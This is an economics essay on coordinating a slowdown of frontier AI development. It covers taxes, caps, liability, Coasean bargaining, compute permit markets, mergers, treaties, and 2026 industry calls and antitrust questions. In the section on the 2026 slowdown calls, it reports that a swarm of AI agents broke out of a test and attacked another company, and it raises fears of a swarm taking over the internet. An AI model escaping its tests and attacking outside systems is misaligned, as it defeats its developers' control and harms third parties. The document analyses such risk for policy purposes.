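A cap is better when the damage from each extra unit rises faster than the gain from it falls, because a small mistake in quantity then does a lot of harm. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold seems to favor a cap if the government knows where the threshold is, since there is no danger below it and possibly a lot just above. Uncertainty about its location can remove this argument. Suppose that crossing the threshold would do 100 of damage and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20 units. Each extra unit in that range then has a 5 percent chance of crossing it, so the expected damage from each extra unit is always 5. This is the first row of the table, where the tax is exactly right.

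The last row gives a better argument for a cap. If someone discovers a training method that gets more out of each unit of computing power, companies will want to use more units just when each has become more dangerous. They would do so under a tax. A cap prevents this, although the government would have to lower it if the danger grew faster than the gains.

### Liability

Taxes and caps require a regulator to estimate the danger in advance. Under liability, a court measures the harm after it happens and makes the company pay. If a release has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage, a company that must pay for all of it has an expected loss of $10 million, which is also the right tax on the release. The company has to estimate the risk itself, and it probably knows its model better than a tax office does.

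Liability deters a company from taking risks only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes what happens when it can't. Suppose an AI company has assets of $100 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and spending $2 billion on safety would halve that chance. The spending would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm, so it is well worth its cost. But the company can lose no more than its $100 billion, so spending the $2 billion would reduce its expected payments by only $500 million, and it does better to take the risk.

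If a company must pay for any harm it causes, this precaution would save it money only if it had more than $400 billion in assets. Under a negligence rule, which holds a company liable only if it was careless, $200 billion would be enough, because a careful company would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. But courts would then have to decide how much care an AI developer should take. Under either rule, the companies with the fewest assets have the weakest reason to be careful, so liability is least likely to restrain a struggling newcomer that takes risks to catch up.

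Shavell considered requiring companies to carry insurance. An insurer that can see how careful companies are will charge safer ones less, which gives them a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. But insurers also have limited assets, and none could pay for a disaster that destroyed much of the economy.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. Suppose an AI release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of uninsurable harm and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of harm. The expected uninsurable harm is $1 billion, so a court would have to award $10 billion in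 punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened to make the company's expected payment equal that harm.

Such an award would be 200 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. Skeptics can add that juries would need to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. The need for the same estimate makes a tax hard to set, although a jury would at least have a real accident to study.

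The proposal also depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the company again could not pay. A company could also avoid punitive damages by preventing the smaller accidents without reducing the larger risk. For example, filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice might do little to stop a more capable model from escaping its developer's control.

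## Property rights, bargaining and merger

An official setting a tax or a judge awarding damages must estimate the harm. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that the parties can sometimes settle the matter themselves, and that economists since Pigou had looked at only one side of the problem. Stopping a factory's smoke spares the neighbors but harms the factory. Coase asked which harm is worth avoiding, whoever causes it.

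### The rancher and the farmer

In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray into a neighbor's field. One steer destroys $1 of crops a year, a second destroys another $2 and a third another $3. Suppose the rancher earns $5 from the first steer, $4 from the second and $2 from the third, before paying for any damage. The third steer destroys more than it earns, so the efficient herd is two steers.

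If the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, the rancher keeps two steers. If it doesn't, the rancher would like to keep three, but the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the third and the rancher will accept anything above $2. Suppose they agree on $2.50.

| | Rancher liable | Rancher not liable |
|---|---|---|
| Steers | 2 | 2 |
| Rancher's gain | $6 | $11.50 |
| Farmer's loss | $0 | $5.50 |
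| Combined gain | $6 | $6 |

When the farmer and the rancher can bargain, the law affects which of them is richer but not how many cattle there are. They can also find remedies that a court would miss. If a field earns the farmer $2 and the cattle do $3 of damage to it, the two do best to leave the field idle and split the $1 they save. If a court only ordered compensation, the farmer would keep planting crops and the cattle would keep trampling them.

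George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. Medema (2020) notes that almost any economist can state the theorem, but that they differ on what it assumes and claims. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives a modern version with three conditions: property rights are clear and perfectly enforced, everyone has complete information, and negotiating costs nothing. The first condition may matter less than it seems. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016) tested it experimentally in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* and found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.

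The theorem works well for the two developers in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing raises the racer's payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 3. If each has a right to race, each will pay the other enough not to race. If each has a right not to face a racing rival, neither gains enough from racing to buy the other's permission. Either way, both pace, provided that a court enforces the contract and nobody else's welfare is at stake.

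### Staying out of the bargain

With more parties, some may do better by not negotiating at all. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (working paper 1997, final version 2000), Dixit and Olson argue that in a truly voluntary bargain, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain.

Bargaining can fail on the street of eight equal shops. Suppose a guard is available for one hour, costs $35 and is worth $10 to each shop. Any four shops can share the cost and come out ahead. But if five join, each can gain by leaving, because the other four will still hire the guard. An arrangement with exactly four members is stable and efficient, but each member gains only $1.25 while each outsider gains $10, and nothing determines which shops will be the four. If every shop joins at random with the same probability, that probability is about 14 percent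 in equilibrium, and the street gets its guard less than 2 percent of the time. If attending the meeting costs each shop $1.50, even the four-member arrangement fails, because the meeting costs each member more than it gains.

Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and show that very small transaction costs can eliminate the efficient outcome. In their analysis, only a form of coercion can restore it.

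A defender of Coase can object that nobody has property rights in the guard's protection, since the shops can't exclude one another from it. Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore use a good that its owner can withhold. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy together, they choose the good cable and each gains 8. Suppose instead that one family refuses to discuss the purchase until the other has bought a cable, and then pays half of what access is worth to it. The buyer now gains 4 from the good cable and 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one, and the family that refused gains 10.

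This result depends on the family being able to ignore every offer until the cable is in place, which Ellingsen and Paltseva think is realistic. It also depends on a family committed to staying out being unable to make an offer of its own first, and they are less sure of this. AI developers could behave the same way when the owner of safety research can license it. Each might decline to fund a joint project and buy access later, which would leave the project too small.

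The cost of preparing to negotiate can also prevent a deal. Suppose that a deal is worth 10, which the parties will split equally, but that one must first spend 6 on lawyers and the other 1. The first party won't negotiate, because it would spend 6 to get 5, even though the deal is worth more than the total cost of 7. The other could offer to share the legal bill, but Anderlini and Felli (2001), in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem*, point out that negotiating over that offer has its own upfront costs, so the problem returns. Firms also can't easily write contracts about things they can't observe, which is one reason Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect bargaining over automation to fail.

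### Secrets and absent parties

Even two willing parties may fail to agree if each knows something the other doesn't, because each gains by misrepresenting it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either valuation could be the higher, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

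Suppose that a developer's gain from an early release and the harm to its rival are each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to $100 million, and that neither company knows the other's figure. A deal to delay the release is worthwhile whenever the harm exceeds the gain. Under the best possible bargaining procedure, the two companies reach a deal only when the harm exceeds the gain by at least $25 million. About 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16 percent of the possible gains from bargaining. Private information by itself is therefore a fairly modest problem for two companies. The loss tends to be much worse when many people share a public good and each can understate its value to them.

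Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm couldn't take part in a bargain. The economist Randall Holcombe applies Coase's reasoning to politics, where people who can negotiate easily make policy together and everyone else has to live with the result. Future generations are an extreme case, since they can't pay a developer to be careful or sell it permission to take risks, and nobody bargains on their behalf. The law's initial assignment of rights therefore decides whether the developer can take those risks, as Coase expected when transaction costs are high.

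The assignment of property rights can matter even when bargaining is free. Someone with $10,000 can't pay more than that to avoid a risk of death, but might refuse $1 million to accept the same risk.

### Which right to assign

If AI companies had a right to develop whatever they liked, billions of people would have to pay them to stop, and each person would have a reason to let the others pay. Newcomers could also announce dangerous projects in order to be paid for abandoning them. Coase considered a rancher who enlarges the herd for this purpose, and dismissed the tactic as a preliminary maneuver that wouldn't affect the final number of cattle. His argument is more convincing for one rancher than for an industry that anyone with enough money can enter.

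If people had a right not to be exposed to the risk, a developer would need everyone's consent, and any one person could refuse or hold out for most of the profit. In practice, this right would amount to a ban unless governments could consent for their citizens.

With tradable permits, no one has to negotiate with the victims. But the government must estimate the danger to decide how many permits to issue, and bargaining was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

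### A permit market for computing power

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a permit scheme modeled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total computing power for them, and auction permits. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run.

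Suppose that when a developer is using *x* units of computing power, another unit is worth 10 − *x* to it. Without permits, developers A and B would each use 10 units. The regulator issues 15 permits. A needs one per unit, and B, whose safeguards are weaker, needs two. At a price of 3 per permit, A stops at 7 units and B, which pays 6 per unit, stops at 4, so together they need exactly 15 permits.

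| How the permits start out | A uses | B uses | A's net payment | B's net payment | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 7 | 4 | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| Free, 7.5 each | 7 | 4 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Free, all to A | 7 | 4 | −24 | 24 | 0 |

As with the cattle, the initial allocation changes who is richer but not what anyone does, so long as both developers take the price as given. But it may affect what they do before the scheme starts. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, explain that carbon markets often give companies free permits to discourage them from moving abroad. If the regulator bases the free permits on past use, companies that expect the scheme have a reason to race beforehand. Bornstein and Bedi prefer to base them on each company's current computing and an energy-efficiency standard. Their scheme aims to save energy and covers only the running of models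 for customers. It would do little to slow a race, because a company that computes more receives more permits.

The multiplier gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards. If B improved its safeguards enough to need only one permit per unit, the price would fall to 2.5 and each developer would use 7.5 units. With auctioned permits, B would gain about 20, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on the improvement. But total computing power would rise from 11 units to 15. If the multipliers measure danger correctly, the total danger would stay the same, because the permits B no longer needed would be used for more training. To reduce the danger, the regulator would have to withdraw some permits.

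The multipliers are also hard to set. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as easier to evaluate than its risk, so evaluators might end up scoring capabilities and reporting the result as risk.

Competition for rank complicates the trading. B's four units are worth 32 to it. If A would gain more than that by shutting B out of the race, A can outbid it for all eight permits and leave them unused. The government could limit how many permits one company may hold, but this would also prevent some useful trades.

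The scheme's main attraction is that it can be monitored. Cloud companies already record and bill for computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work showing that these companies can also tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. Christoph would rely on random audits and rising penalties. If a permit costs 3 and an audit catches a missing one 10 percent of the time, the fine must be at least 30 to make cheating unprofitable.

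Companies could also evade the cap without hiding anything. If only runs above a certain size need permits, a developer can divide a large run into several small ones. This can also defeat limits built into individual chips, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) acknowledges. Another loophole is distillation, in which a developer uses the outputs of a large model to train a small one with less computing power. To close it, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computing power used in a project, not just the last run. The forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* would cap the total computing power that a company uses for internal research, which would remove most of the benefit of dividing runs.

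Carbon markets usually let companies save unused permits for later years. This is fairly harmless for carbon dioxide, which does its damage over decades. An AI developer, however, could save permits for three years and use them all on a single training run far larger than the regulator had planned for.

Christoph reports that emissions covered by the European scheme have fallen by about 47 percent since 2005, after regulators tightened a cap that was too loose at first. Some of that fall would have happened anyway. The regulators had years to correct their mistake because no single ton of emissions could cause a catastrophe.

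### One owner

Coase also described merger as an alternative to bargaining. A merged firm bears all the harm its parts do to one another, so a single owner of the ranch and the farm would keep two steers without consulting anyone, and a single owner of the thousand fish farms would install every filter. Shared ownership of one resource can achieve some of this without a merger, as in Ostrom's Törbel.

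Gan's model of racing developers suggests that a merger might make development slower and safer. In its illustrative scenario, three competing companies finish the race in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they chose a common pace to maximize their joint payoff, as a merged company would, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The model does not include the merged company's ability to pool chips and researchers, which would let it go faster if it wanted to.

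A merged company would still ignore harm to outsiders. Suppose that three developers are worth $500 billion each, that a catastrophe would wipe out all three and cost everyone else $100 trillion, and that a year's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If the three merged, the delay would save the new company an expected $30 billion and everyone else an expected $2 trillion. The company would therefore not delay if doing so cost it more than $30 billion.

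| Who decides | Expected loss that a year's delay avoids |
|---|---|
| One developer | $10 billion |
| The merged company | $30 billion |
| Someone who counts everyone | $2,030 billion |

If the delay cost $50 billion in profits, the merged company would refuse it, even though it would be worth about forty times that much. In Gan's scenario, the companies slow down a great deal to avoid their own losses, but that result depends on how much the owners stand to lose.

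A public project might take more of the harm into account. In 2023, three researchers proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a small pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

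If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. Replacing them with a single developer that has the same 2 percent chance would lower the total risk to 2 percent. But the joint project might be more dangerous than any of the five, since it would have more computing power and a mistaken approach to safety could go unchallenged. Customers would also lose, because a merged developer could charge as much as a cartel.

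The concentration of power is probably the more serious drawback. Bornstein and Bedi worry that a few companies could develop general AI and that no government could then stop them. A single project would face even fewer checks. Coase called government a kind of "super-firm" that can seize property and never has to face a competitor, and warned that its rules would not necessarily be efficient. A government that also controlled the only advanced AI would depend less on its citizens and so, by Dafoe's argument, have less reason to treat them well.

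Companies also have to agree to merge, and each can hold out for better terms, as in Olson's cartels. A government can compel companies in its own territory but not a rival state, which might see a joint project among allies as a reason to speed up.

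## Agreements between companies and treaties between states

No court can make a state sign a treaty, and most treaties let a member leave after giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member must do better by staying than by leaving, given how the others will respond. Companies in one country could ask their government to enforce an agreement between them, but in the United States the agreement may be illegal.

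### Why stable treaties are often small

Scott Barrett modeled how this requirement affects environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, treaty members do what is best for them as a group, and every other country does what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simplified version, ten identical countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of 12, and each cut is worth 5 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country will cut alone, because it would pay 12 to gain 5. Two countries acting together would gain only 10 each, so they won't cut either. Three would gain 15 each, which is 3 more than the cost. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting and it would lose its 3, so it stays. But a fourth country won't join, because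 it gets 15 outside without paying, while inside it would get 20 and pay 12, leaving 8.

| Value of one cut to each country | Gain per country if all ten cut | Members of a stable treaty | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 13 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 38 | 3 | 30% |

The number of countries in a stable treaty is the cost of a cut divided by its value to one country, rounded up. If cooperation is barely worthwhile, every country stays because any departure would end the treaty. When each cut is very valuable, most countries leave because a few will keep making cuts without them.

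In Barrett's own model, countries choose how much to cut, and each extra cut costs more and brings less benefit than the last. For ten countries, his formulas give a treaty of all ten when full cooperation would raise each country's payoff by about 0.01 percent, but a treaty of three when it would raise payoffs by 25 percent. He reached a similar conclusion for repeated games in which countries can renegotiate after someone cheats. Enforcement is difficult because members can punish a deserter only by cutting less themselves, which hurts them too.

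Trade penalties are a better threat. With cuts worth 5, a member of a ten-country treaty gets 38 and a country that left would get 45, so any penalty above 7 would keep all ten in. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a common minimum carbon price put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In his model of the world economy, treaties without penalties achieved almost nothing, while small tariffs could hold a large club together, though less easily at high carbon prices. Members collect the tariff revenue, so they have some reason to carry out the threat.

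The penalty grows with the number of countries that impose it. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 1 unit, nine members can keep a tenth from leaving, but three can't persuade a fourth to join.

An AI club could deny outsiders advanced chips instead of taxing their exports. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called in September 2026 for blocking sales of the most advanced ones. But a country has a reason to join only if joining would end the penalty, so a permanent ban may slow a rival down without encouraging it to cooperate.

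### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop trading in these chemicals with nonmembers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to pay into a fund for the poorer countries' additional costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals.

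The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only in industrialized countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China, as a developing country, had no limit. A member that missed its target for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent, but no country had to accept a target for that period. Canada was heading for a large shortfall and withdrew. The countries that remained bound by their targets met them as a group, partly because industry in eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990. Global carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

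The payoffs also differed, so the trade restrictions should not get credit for the whole difference. A US government study estimated that the Montreal cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined. The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and it could press others to join while making cuts it wanted to make anyway. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes.

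As in the Montreal case, AI has few producers, and they need specialized equipment. But what they would have to give up is closer to Kyoto, because no harmless substitute exists for a more capable model. Most importantly, the leading country in the Montreal case stood to gain even by acting alone. Whether the leading country in AI would gain by slowing down alone depends on how dangerous its government thinks the race is.

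### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay about AI systems that design their own successors. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A company in an assurance game would have this preference, although a company in a prisoner's dilemma might falsely claim to have it.

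On July 28, about 1,200 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They cited "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy expert who had talked to many of them said they wanted only the option of a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). One count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was missing.

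Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, which would be true in either an assurance game or a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge would help companies in an assurance game but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

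By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. That hope makes sense only if a company can bear the consequences of slowing down before it has an agreement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, gave two reasons for urgency. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

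1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did. Berkowitz (2026) records the replies in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a Google researcher's comment on the July statement.

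Altman matched the least demanding of the three steps. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but doesn't have to slow down, so his reply doesn't show that OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic did. It could still matter, because rivals that learn of each other's progress sooner can sustain pacing in cases where they otherwise couldn't.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, answered that the companies were already free to slow down. If they wanted to avoid superintelligence, he wrote, the simplest course was "for you to agree not to build it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process to replace product liability.

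Sacks would be right if the danger were great enough for a company to gain by slowing down alone, or if its rivals would follow, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The companies may also lawfully slow down separately, but he told them to agree to it, and antitrust law restricts such agreements.

Other critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Safety rules can protect established companies from newcomers. An approval process that costs $50 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could keep a start-up out of the market. Established companies might therefore support the process even if they didn't believe in the danger. The danger could still be real, but these companies' support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is a good one.

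### Has anyone slowed down?

A few companies have slowed their AI development, by weeks rather than years. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its own model training, according to Axios. In August it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch in September to strengthen safeguards. It has since released Astra and an improved version.

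Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to work on alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei considered this substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also adopted a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones.

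Parekh (2026) points out that the law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company trains a new model every 90 days and would otherwise use each one immediately to help build the next. Even if all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, and the company would produce 13 percent fewer models a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would mean 40 to 50 percent fewer. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

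These delays don't settle which game the companies are playing. Each company acted alone, which counts against the claim that none can risk doing so. But six weeks may be too short to lose many customers, and some of the work would have been necessary anyway. Parekh also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. If investors reward caution, a company that slows down isn't sacrificing much, but one morning's share price is weak evidence of that because the announcement contained so much else.

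In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that voluntary restraint will go further, and says Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Amodei still regards a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable".

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead explains that an agreement to pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

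The design of the pause affects the legal risk. In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer whose model is found to have dangerous capabilities in outside tests stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because then there is no agreement. A formal commitment is much riskier. Separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

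A pause is more likely to hold if it includes commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for leaving, but each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement.

Four chatbot subscribers brought such a case in September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that includes xAI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on speed would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The subscribers are in the position of the bakers' customers, who pay more if the bakers stop competing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors, so public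 support for a slowdown may not be enough. But the more clearly each company promises to slow down if the others do, the better the promise works in an assurance game and the more it resembles an offer to collude.

A court would have to distinguish an agreement that corrects an externality from one that creates a new harm. Suppose that a slowdown costs subscribers $10 billion in delayed improvements, raises the companies' profits by $4 billion, and spares everyone else an expected $20 billion of harm. Society gains $14 billion. A cartel with the same effects on subscribers and profits but no effect on safety would leave society $6 billion worse off. Since the companies' invoices and accounts would look identical in both cases, the court could tell them apart only by estimating the danger.

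American courts may refuse to consider that estimate. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. This is the economic argument for correcting an externality, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to learn whether a judge accepts it.

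A court could look at the agreement's terms as well as the size of the danger. An agreement aimed at safety does not need to cover prices or divide up customers. It can restrict a specified dangerous activity, let an outside evaluator decide when the restriction ends, and allow a newcomer that meets the same standard to compete. These terms would rule out the most profitable abuses, but the conflict of interest would remain, because even a narrow pause gives established companies time without new rivals.

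Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department, for example, can review a proposed agreement and state whether it intends to sue. One expert pointed to industries' long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if regulators accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would have to consider many other social goals too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

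Guidance would reassure companies about the regulators who issued it, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. A statute would be more reliable. Felstead observes that if Congress required every developer to stop at a specified level of danger, obeying the law would plainly not be a conspiracy. This unexpectedly supports the reduction thesis, because the standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is an outside authority that changes the payoffs, and the companies may need one even to make their own agreement legal.

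### Accords, checks and outsiders

Six companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, but they may make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because auditors who already know a company's systems could check compliance.

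Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. An agreement on these principles might attract many countries, including China, but Barrett's model suggests caution because a treaty can easily gain members by requiring little of them.

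China's government has promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. So Chinese officials may see the same danger as Amodei. But the essay doesn't commit the government to slowing down, and China has not offered to do so if the United States does.

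| Measure | Is it binding? | Who could check it? | Who is outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No, the company can end it | Evaluators inside the company | Every other developer |
| White House accord | No | Auditors whom the companies hire | Chinese developers and American companies that haven't signed |
| Manchester Compact | Countries have not yet agreed on it | Undecided, though Britain wants independent checks | Undecided |
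| China's planned AI law | Yes, if passed, for companies in China | Chinese regulators | Developers abroad |

Amodei compares the embedded evaluators with the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors work because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's rivals can punish it by speeding up, but only if they see the evaluators' findings. An evaluator who reports only to the company gives rivals no reason to trust that company.

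States would have more trouble checking one another. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty in force from 2011 to 2026, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could count missiles and warheads. Inspectors could likewise count the chips in a large data center, but the count wouldn't show what researchers were using the chips for. Inspectors with enough access to find out could also learn the trade secrets that a rival state most wants.

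Open-weight developers are the hardest to include. Some, such as Meta, signed the accord, but many of the strongest are Chinese. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), China's draft AI export controls would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Once a developer has published a model, no later agreement can recall the copies.

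The gap between the leaders and everyone else also limits how long a slowdown can last. Suppose outsiders are six months behind. If the leaders stop completely, the outsiders catch up in six months. If the leaders continue at half speed, it takes a year. Outsiders that learn from the leaders' models might take longer, since they would have less to learn from. In the example with ten countries, an outsider benefits from the members' cuts without undoing them, but an outsider that keeps developing AI can eventually create the danger the members were avoiding.

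For this reason, Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that an American slowdown isn't enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei instead stresses what careful developers can do to reduce the risks, and opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

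Their disagreement is partly about how China would respond. If China would race whatever the United States did, a pause would only give away part of the American lead. If China would slow down once it believed that the United States had, the two countries are in an assurance game, and a pause might start the negotiations. A short, verifiable pause would test this without giving up much of the lead. But if China didn't slow down, that wouldn't prove it prefers to race, because its leaders might have doubted that the pause was real.

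## When there is more than one equilibrium

If China and the United States would each slow down once it trusted the other to do the same, they would only need a way to start slowing down together, not a penalty to keep them slow. A Pigouvian tax may not provide that way, because it corrects each party's choice while taking everyone else's behavior as given, and when everyone else is racing, one party's restraint may help nobody.

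### Ten firms

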